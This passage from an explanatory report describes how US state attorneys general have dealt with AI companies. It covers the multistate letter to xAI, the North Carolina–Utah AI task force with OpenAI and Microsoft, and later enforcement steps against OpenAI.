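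The 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI after their meeting responded sensibly to the company's cooperation. In the letter, quoted by Mondaq, they told the company that, having let its tools "run rampant for a time", it "must do more than disable their use". Because of the meeting, they were polite and gave xAI a chance to answer questions before most of their states opened formal investigations, but they did not reduce what they expected the company to fix.

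### The North Carolina and Utah task force

Some officials have worked with the companies. In November 2025 Jeff Jackson, the Democratic attorney general of North Carolina, and Derek Brown, his Republican counterpart in Utah, announced an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft as its first industry members. They wanted it to identify emerging risks, develop basic safeguards for developers to adopt, especially ones that protect children, and give attorneys general a standing forum to follow the technology.

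The task force can give state offices expertise they lack, since few employ anyone who has trained a large model. Engineers may also explain a problem more freely in a working group than in reply to a subpoena, and safeguards that OpenAI and Microsoft helped design are likely to be practical. But the companies can leave at any time, and the task force's recommendations do not bind them. Taking part also helps a company under investigation, because it can say it is working with attorneys general of both parties.

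Less than a month after the announcement, the coalition of 42 attorneys general sent its list of 16 safeguards to both companies. Neither North Carolina nor Utah was among the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026, which may reflect a better relationship with the company or only different priorities. Utah's experience suggests that an official can cooperate with a company and still confront it. In August 2026, nine months after Brown announced the task force with OpenAI, his office joined Iowa's demand that the company preserve its records and stop the tests.
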